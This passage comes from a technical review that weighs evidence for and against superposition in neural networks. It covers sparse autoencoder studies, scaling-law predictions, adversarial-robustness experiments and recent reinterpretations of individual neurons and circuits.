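A later study explains part of the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many latents reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing some stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The study used this ratio because unstable latents are active less often.

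The directions of the unstable latents still lay mostly in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space that was similar from one dictionary to the next, so these latents were not random noise. Different runs had divided the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data, where the autoencoders recovered the region containing a group of known features but not the individual features.

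The plane in which a model represents the weekdays shows how dictionaries trained from different seeds could disagree. If the model uses a continuous circle, one dictionary might place its latents at the seven days and another halfway between them, and both could reconstruct the circle about equally well. Disagreement between seeds is therefore compatible with superposition. But it means that at least some latents reflect one of several possible ways to divide a space, so we can't count features by counting latents.

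### Dictionaries of untrained transformers

Interpretable latents could also reflect the text the model processes rather than anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer and training a dictionary on the result. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training the transformer had created richer structure than the data alone contained.

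Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several untrained versions:

- one with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread,
- one with random weights everywhere except in the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back,
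- the original model as it was before training began.

A further control was to feed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, which destroys any consistent relation between the text and the activations.

For each version, they trained TopK dictionaries with 64 latents per dimension and sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. A large Llama model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to predict whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar in trained and random models. The gap in description scores was larger in small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference.

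Latents in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The description scores did not reflect this difference, because a description like "active on the word *span*" is easy to check.

A random transformer may also contain a trivial kind of superposition. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the residual stream of the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested has 4,096 dimensions. Before training, each token has its own random vector, so features such as "the current token is *span*" lie along about 50,000 almost perpendicular directions. Only one of these features is active at each position, and a simple decoder can read them all. An autoencoder that finds them has correctly identified more features than dimensions in a network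 that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve this kind of sparse structure in their input. In small experiments, they also found signs that random layers can make their input look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Some interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to how descriptions were written and scored, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*. Heap and colleagues object to using average description scores as evidence that dictionaries of trained models contain more than dictionaries of random ones, but they do not claim that they contain nothing more.

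Bricken and colleagues had given a stronger reason to think that their latents reflect the model. The autoencoder never receives the model's output, so if a latent that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic text more likely, the data alone cannot explain it. The random-weights test does not undermine this argument, because an untrained model has no sensible output to steer. The argument supports the claim that the model uses a direction for Arabic, but it does not show whether such directions outnumber the model's dimensions.

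### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data built to have superposition, with 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The setup favoured the autoencoders, which had exactly 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the correct number of active ones.

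When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last of which contain smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

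This test is hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in a reading is typically √(20/100), or about 0.45, nearly half the size of the signal. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the information was available and that the other autoencoders failed to use it.

For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds. In the first, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the vectors that compute the latents from the activations were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only when each latent switched on and what it added to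 the reconstruction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text (random guessing scores 0.5). The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
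|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Reading vectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the latents were also almost as accurate when the directions stayed close to random, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Some of these latents appeared to represent abstract concepts, such as future events and deadlines. The researchers conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

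The evidence is strong for probing and descriptions but weaker for editing. The editing score averages two parts: how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The dictionary with fixed random directions improved on that score by only about a quarter as much as the trained one did. In a later layer of the same model, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only about 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish between dictionaries there.

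The dictionary with directions close to random matched the trained one in editing, but a cosine of 0.8 still leaves substantial room for learning. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, each direction can include a learned component of length 0.6. That is enough for a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature direction, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even in a fully trained dictionary, the main "starts with S" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied had a cosine of only about 0.6 with its probe. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which reduces the learned component to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, compared with about 0.55 for fixed random directions. A small amount of learning therefore seems to improve editing considerably.

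The dictionaries also differ statistically. Across two models, three layers and several designs, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

### Better designs and steering

Defenders of dictionary learning can reply that these are faults of particular autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, are designed to address splitting and absorption. They are trained to reconstruct the activation vector from the first latents in the dictionary alone, from a larger set that includes those latents, and so on. If the smallest set contains a "starts with S" latent but no "short" latent, the "starts with S" latent has to respond to the word "short" too, because no other latent in that set can.

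On the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered no more features overall than BatchTopK or JumpReLU autoencoders. They found somewhat more of the moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones. However, the features in this data occurred independently, and none was a special case of another, so the data did not contain the problem that the Matryoshka design is meant to solve.

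Disagreement between seeds may be partly fixable too. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had more stable latents.

Evidence from applications is mixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found no way to combine dictionaries with simpler probes that consistently beat the simpler probes alone. *AxBench*, which introduced a benchmark for steering, reported that even simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders. A later paper, which the Stanford web page *Methodological disaster zone* lists as a response, argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

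Neither outcome would settle whether a model uses superposition. Steering requires only a direction that affects the output, and a layer with fewer features than dimensions also has such directions. A layer could also have many superposed features that current autoencoders cannot isolate, and steering with the autoencoders' latents would then work badly.

### What a failure would have meant

Wide dictionaries contain interpretable latents, as the superposition hypothesis predicted, but this raises the probability of superposition only modestly because such latents have other possible explanations. Perpendicular features that occur in many combinations can produce them, as the nine coloured shapes show. So can a continuous curve that a dictionary cuts into pieces, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights also contain latents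 with good descriptions.

A failure would have been even weaker evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data in which superposition was certain, and most still missed nearly all the features. If dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had been uninterpretable, researchers could reasonably have blamed the training method, the width or the penalty. Bricken and colleagues had already responded to a small-scale failure in a similar way. They found that standard dictionary-learning methods overfitted their data, so they changed the method and kept the hypothesis.

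There would have been little reason to believe that the model had more features than dimensions if a dictionary with about as many latents as dimensions had reconstructed the activations well, and wider ones had added only splits and combinations. A fair test would allow two latents per dimension, or 1,536 in GPT-2 Small, because a latent's strength can't be negative, so a feature that takes both signs needs two. Leask and colleagues found that wider dictionaries kept reducing the error, with about the same number of active latents, and that some of the added latents carried new information.

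This is better evidence than interpretability, because the comparison could have had the opposite result. It counts against the simplest alternative, a layer with at most 768 sparse features along separate directions. It doesn't rule out curves, which a wider dictionary can also approximate more closely. It also doesn't show that training produced the extra structure, because Leask and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where the roughly 50,000 token identities would already outnumber the 768 dimensions.

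## Predictions of superposition tested on trained networks

Researchers can also test superposition without listing a model's features, by working out what it implies for something they can measure, such as the model's loss or its resistance to attack. These predictions need extra assumptions, including a choice of what to count as a feature. If a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong rather than the superposition hypothesis.

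### Compound words spread over several neurons

If a layer has more features than neurons, it has to combine polysemantic neurons to tell the features apart. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such combinations in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They defined a feature as any property of the input that most people would recognise. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear classifier that can use only a few of a layer's neurons.

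They expected to find superposition in the early layers, which have to recognise compound words such as "social security" from separate tokens. Such phrases probably far outnumber the neurons. Only one can end at a given position in a text, so two of these features are never active together.

For each of 21 compound words, the researchers collected 2,000 passages that ended in the compound word and 8,000 that ended in one of its words paired with a different word. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

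Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if the features are rotated relative to the neurons, so the researchers compared the neurons with random directions. The 50 best neurons in a layer identified compound words better than the 50 best random directions did, which suggests that the features are at least partly aligned with neurons. The researchers also designed an idealised circuit that recognises many phrases in few dimensions. The circuit needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, and this combination was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

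The three neurons could still have separate, clear meanings. A model might recognise "living female footballer" by combining one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Shi and colleagues point out that the tests do not rule out this kind of explanation for the compound words.

Gurnee and colleagues also did not try to show that a layer has more features than neurons, although they wrote that a conclusive demonstration of superposition would require this. They thought it was evident that models have more features than neurons, partly because GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than its roughly 5 million neurons. But a model does not need a separate feature for each person, since thirty on-off properties have enough combinations to distinguish about a billion people.

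Finding dedicated neurons for all 21 phrases would have been only weak evidence against superposition, because the most important features also get their own dimensions in small networks with known features. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find dedicated neurons for broad properties of a text, such as its language. They found neurons that responded almost exclusively to French, Go code or patent documents. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons), but by only 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000).

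The theory allows both shared and dedicated neurons, so neither finding alone could have refuted it. The results are still some evidence for it, because the researchers had reasons to expect compound words to share neurons and broad properties to have their own.

### How fast loss falls with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived a more precise prediction. The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of model size. They asked how fast the loss should fall with the model's width, m, if the shortage of dimensions is what limits performance.

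They trained small reconstruction networks on features that differed in frequency. By adjusting weight decay, they could make a network store only the most common features or nearly all of them, without changing the data. The two cases have different consequences:

- *Weak superposition.* The network stores about m features cleanly and drops the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1).
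- *Strong superposition.* The network stores all the features, and the loss comes from interference. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so the squared error from interference, and with it the loss, falls as 1/m.

In the small networks with strong superposition, the 1/m rule held for a wide range of frequency distributions. It failed when a few features were much more common than the rest, in which case the exponent was closer to 2(α − 1).

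Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature in real language models. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1, widening a model from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions should reduce the loss by about 18% under weak superposition and by 50% under strong superposition. Across four families of open models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, which corresponds to a reduction of about 47%. This is much closer to the prediction of strong superposition, although the fitted exponent is below the predicted value of 1 by a little more than twice the stated margin.

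Treating tokens as features limits what the result can show. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and widths of at most a few thousand dimensions, so they were certain to have more features than dimensions, even before training. The exponent could still have turned out differently. As Shi and colleagues note, the analysis also covers only the last step of the model, which compares its final vector with a vector for each token. It does not measure features in the intermediate layers.

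Depth is another complication, because larger models are usually both wider and deeper. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 combinations of size and shape, trading depth against width at each parameter budget. The depth with the lowest loss grew roughly as the 0.46th power of the budget, so making a model as wide as possible was not the best use of its parameters. They also measured how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs, and how much those responses overlap. This measure correlated closely with loss within each budget of 10 million parameters or more, but they do not treat it as a count of features.

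An exponent of 0.3 would have been evidence against the idea that interference between tokens limits the loss, but only weak evidence against the superposition hypothesis. Most of the loss could come from the transformer layers, which the small networks leave out. The models could also store thousands of abstract features in superposition without those features determining how loss depends on width.

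### Attacks that exploit overlapping directions

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could be one reason. Interference between sparse features is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an input on which many small errors add up.

Suppose an attacker changes the value of each feature i by δᵢ, where the list of changes has length η. Before any ReLU, the reading of a target feature t changes by

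δ₁(w₁ · w_t) + δ₂(w₂ · w_t) + … + δ_d(w_d · w_t).

For directions of length 1, this sum is at most η if they are perpendicular, but it can reach η√(d/m) if d of them are spread evenly over m dimensions. With four features per dimension, the same attack budget therefore has up to twice the effect.

In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, with changes to the input limited to a tenth of the average input's length. They were "hesitant to speculate" about real networks because adversarial examples have good explanations that do not involve superposition. For instance, if a feature is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by only 0.01 in the right direction shifts the feature by 1, even if the network represents no other features.

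Stevinson and colleagues tested the link more directly in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They studied classifiers that compress an input x into a narrow layer, h = Ex, and compute a score wᵢ · h for each class. The features here are the classes. A change δ to the input alters the difference between the scores of classes a and b by (w_a − w_b) · Eδ. For a given length of δ, the most effective attack therefore points along

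Eᵀ(w_a − w_b).

In the trained networks, the input direction of each class lined up with the vector used to compute its score. The best attack therefore also uses classes other than a and b, to the extent that their directions overlap with w_a − w_b.

Shi and colleagues describe three checks of this account on artificial data. First, attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted direction. This was nearly inevitable, because the formula for that direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Second, the share of attacks designed for one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data led independently trained networks to arrange their classes more similarly. Third, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

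The last check could easily have failed, and a failure would have undermined this explanation of adversarial examples. But it removes superposition by widening the layer, so it does not compare networks of the same width.

The evidence from vision transformers trained on small photographs in ten classes is correlational. As Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the class scores, the attacks matched the pattern of interference between classes more closely. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability in networks with too few dimensions, but leave open whether it is necessary and whether it matters in networks with enough dimensions.

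### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by including attacked inputs in its training data. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, this training might work by reducing superposition. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 known features into 20 dimensions. They estimated the number of features per dimension from the lengths of the feature directions. Across networks trained at different levels of sparsity, this estimate correlated with vulnerability to adversarial examples at about 0.99. Adversarial training lowered both the estimate and the vulnerability. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the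 robust one.

Factors other than the number of features affected vulnerability. It dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, and the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

Gorton and Lewis then examined versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They had no list of features and so could not measure superposition directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four of the network's stages. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier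 to reconstruct. They could think of no other change that would produce the effect, and argued that the result supported the hypothesis because it was surprising and the hypothesis had predicted it.

Adversarial training could also lower a dictionary's reconstruction error without changing superposition. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular features, and therefore no superposition, and usually 20 of them are active. A dictionary limited to eight active latents will reconstruct the layer poorly. If adversarial training reduces the number of active features to eight and leaves the features perpendicular, the same kind of dictionary can reconstruct the layer perfectly.

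Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, then calculated each latent's share of the total activation:

pᵢ = (total strength of latent i over all inputs) / (total strength of all latents)

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − p_n ln p_n).

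Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The researchers divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

This ratio can overstate or understate superposition. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a dictionary can use nine latents for six perpendicular properties. If all nine are equally common, F = 9 in six dimensions, so the ratio is 1.5 even though there is no superposition. Conversely, two perpendicular features with shares of 99% and 1% give F = 1.06, although a layer needs two dimensions to store both without interference.

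The count also depends on the dictionary. In a test on a small network, F stopped growing with dictionary size when the penalty on the latents' strengths was large enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks analysed in the same way, not as a literal count of features. Even in such comparisons, a fixed penalty removes more latents from a network with weaker activations, so a change in F could partly reflect a change in activation scale.

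Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower F, the number of effective features. F rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that had to distinguish only two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity has to drop some. They could not explain all the patterns, such as why mild adversarial training raised F in some tasks while stronger training lowered it.

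| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained image classifiers | ResNet18 on ImageNet | Small networks and ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Substitute for measuring superposition | Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents | Effective number of latents |
| Effect of adversarial training | Error falls | Number rises or falls, depending on the task, the width and the layer |

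The results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the other datasets have at most ten, so ResNet18 may have had little spare capacity on ImageNet. In that case, Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features. The two measures could also give conflicting results for the same network, because a dictionary can spread its activity over more latents and still reconstruct the layer better. Neither study measured the overlap between features in a real classifier.

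Bereska and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. It is stronger evidence against the additional assumption that adversarial training works by reducing the number of features. A network could become more robust by rearranging its overlapping features, as Gorton and Lewis's small networks seem to have done. Even if superposition had nothing to do with adversarial examples, networks could still use it.

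### Tasks without sparse features

Superposition should be useful only when features are sparse. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment that Bereska and colleagues designed to check their measure at different levels of superposition. They expected to produce those levels by compressing transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some of the transformers had learned the task, and others had weights compiled from a written program.

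The researchers compressed the residual stream into fewer and fewer dimensions. The effective number of features, F, settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. Compression below that number of dimensions reduced F as well and eventually destroyed the model's performance. F never clearly exceeded the number of dimensions.

The measure therefore does not detect superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks lack sparse features, since reversing or sorting a sequence requires similar patterns of activity on every input. This explanation agrees with the theory, but they proposed it only after seeing the result, and they did not measure how sparse the features were. A much higher F would have matched their original expectation, so neither result would have counted against superposition.

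### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes computation most of the time. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each input. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. If only active neurons require computation, the model can replace one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without computing more.

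Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction on small reconstruction networks with 100 known features. They compared an ordinary network with 20 dimensions to mixtures that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension. The mixtures had close to one feature per dimension, and the ratio fell as the number of experts rose. The ordinary network also reconstructed its inputs better, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures may therefore have shown less superposition partly because they stored fewer features.

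The trend among the mixtures may partly come from how Chaudhari and colleagues calculated features per dimension. They weighted each expert by how much the router uses it, then divided by the number of active experts, which was one, two and five in the three mixtures. Their paper describes the weight both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average share of the output. The probabilities add up to the number of active experts, but the shares add up to 1. If they used the shares, the calculated features per dimension would fall as more experts become active, even if each expert stored its features as before. This would not affect the comparison between the ordinary network and the mixture with four experts, because that mixture uses only one expert at a time.

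In September 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that they had not identified a direct test of the 2022 prediction. The experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues is such a test, but only for artificial data. To test the prediction in a language model, researchers would first need a way to count the features. Shi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into several sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. The neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, but splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well.

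If mixture-of-experts language models turned out to have as much superposition as ordinary ones, the argument about compute would be the first thing to doubt. It depends on a model being able to activate neurons individually, but a router activates a whole expert at a time, so features within an expert would still have to compete for its neurons.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Lee and colleagues' counterexamples to linear representation include a recurrent network that stores a sequence in concentric layers. Recurrent networks process a sequence one token at a time and store information about it in a single vector. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. If features are directions, a network should have a separate direction for each token at each position, such as "B in second place". The smallest networks instead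 used magnitude to mark the position.

A simplified version works like the digits of a decimal number. Suppose each token has one direction, and the network multiplies it by 1 in first place, 0.1 in second and 0.01 in third. The sequence A, B, C becomes

h = w_A + 0.1w_B + 0.01w_C.

To repeat the sequence, the network identifies the largest component, outputs the token it represents, subtracts that component and scales up the remainder. "B in second place" and "B in third place" are stored along the same direction and differ only in size, so no linear subspace belongs to the second position alone.

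The researchers checked this by learning a scale for each position and using it to replace one stored token with another. The networks then usually produced the altered sequence. Larger networks trained on the same task did have linear representations.

In a linear representation, scaling a feature's vector should change only the feature's intensity, but here multiplying B's vector by ten moves B from third place to second. A defender of linear representation could redefine the feature as "B", with a value that depends on where B occurs. That makes h a sum of scaled directions again, but scaling B's vector still changes B's position.

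Recurrent networks can also use direction to keep track of time. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which small networks had to output each input after a fixed delay. In the linear networks, a stored feature's direction turned at each step and lined up with the vector used to compute the output only when the feature was due. The best two-dimensional networks could store five features with no delay, but only one with a delay of three steps or more.

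The networks studied by Csordás and colleagues refute the claim that neural networks represent everything linearly, but not the superposition hypothesis, which requires only that networks store many features as overlapping directions. They also pose a problem for methods that detect only directions, because a sparse autoencoder trained on such a network could recover the tokens without their order.

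## Studies of individual neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because a model's own neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. Several studies published in 2026 re-examined neurons with newer tools and found them easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. These findings bear on superposition because researchers originally proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons.

A transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between tokens. Each neuron reads the residual stream, computes a number a, and adds a × w to the stream, where the vector w is the same for every input. A neuron can therefore be mixed in two ways. Unrelated texts may activate it, or w may carry unrelated concepts.

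### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units in a model that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Most researchers built circuits from dictionary latents because they believed circuits of neurons would be far too large. In a 2026 paper, Arora and colleagues tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher score than "has". The difference between the two scores, m, measures how well the model does this.

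To evaluate a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed the circuit's faithfulness,

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here m(C) is the difference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the difference in the whole model, and m(∅) is the difference with every unit at its average. A perfectly faithful circuit scores 1. They then set the circuit's units to their averages and left the rest of the model intact. This second score, called completeness, is 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters for the task.

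Neurons did much better in Arora and colleagues' study than in earlier comparisons, partly because earlier studies had represented an MLP layer by the 4,096 entries of the vector it adds to the residual stream, which have no special status. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the layer's 14,336 neurons, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

They also used a better estimate of each neuron's effect on m, called RelP. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient as an activation moves in small steps between its values on two contrasting sentences. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations fitted to one input, so it needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of dictionary latents. Neurons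 also have no reconstruction error, whereas a circuit of latents may need an extra term for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, a circuit for one function would be tiny even though it shared all its neurons with other functions. The result removes a practical reason for preferring dictionaries, at least on this task, but provides little evidence about whether neurons have single meanings.

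### The car circuit, read again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a bolder claim in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that both famous examples from InceptionV1 were misread: the neuron for cats and cars, and the circuit that spreads a car signal over dog neurons.

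The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) describes the new readings in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team attributes the old reading to the way researchers synthesised images to excite a neuron. ImageNet, the photographs used for training, contains so many cats and dogs that the search for the image that most excited the neuron also picked up whiskers and fur. The team constrained the search to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also examined what suppresses it most.

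It is often easy to find one phrase that covers a neuron's known responses. The V-shape interpretation has more support than that kind of fit alone, because the neuron also responds to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. However, it less obviously fits the cat legs that Olah and colleagues had listed.

The car circuit matters more because it was the original evidence for superposition. If the network saved neurons by spreading the car signal across dog neurons, some later neuron had to combine their outputs to recover it. Cammarata found that no later neuron does this. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the synthesised images showed dogs because dogs are common in the training data. The team traced gradients and cut connections, and found that the signal goes on to both car circuits and dog circuits. On this reading, the neurons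 detect a single property, facing the camera, that is useful for recognising both cars and dogs, so there is no separate car signal to recover.

Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described. The new reading removes the example that first suggested superposition in a trained network, but it doesn't affect the theorems or the results from small networks with known features.

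### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer had been the other reason for pessimism, because hardly any of its neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that flaws in the old architecture, made worse by weak tools, had caused most of the apparent disorder.

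Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions divided these concepts among more specific neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should have combined unrelated features instead.

In a more extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata reduced one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two others responded to many kinds of circle.

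These results count against the superposition hypothesis more directly than the new reading of the car circuit does, because the experiments created the shortage that should produce superposition. The test with ten neurons is the weaker of the two. Superposition helps only with sparse features, and curves may be common enough in photographs that merging similar ones works better. A particular kind of car appears in few photographs, so the last layer is a better test. But even there, merging similar cars may work better than storing each one separately, especially if confusing them does little harm. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues also merged features when they always occurred together and space was short.

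### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect inputs related to the ones it already detects, then inputs related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

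Superposition and recursive generalization predict different groupings of features within a neuron. A network that packs features to save space can combine any two that rarely occur together, so a neuron's meanings need not be related. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, a chain of related steps should connect their meanings. Accidental sharing, which depends on random initial weights, would not produce such a chain either. Researchers can look for the chain by comparing versions of the network saved during training. Cammarata did this with the least legible neurons of the original InceptionV1 architecture and found that they had expanded to respond to related features.

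But related meanings do not rule out superposition. Prieto and colleagues' word network had too few dimensions to give each word its own, and it still gave related words similar directions. Cammarata's evidence therefore counts more against arbitrary packing than against superposition with correlated features.

The essay also estimates how many neurons in a large language model are clean. In current models, a neuron usually multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

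a = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

Here r is the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's two reading vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the essay counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand about 2% to 4%. The exact share depends on what counts as one job.

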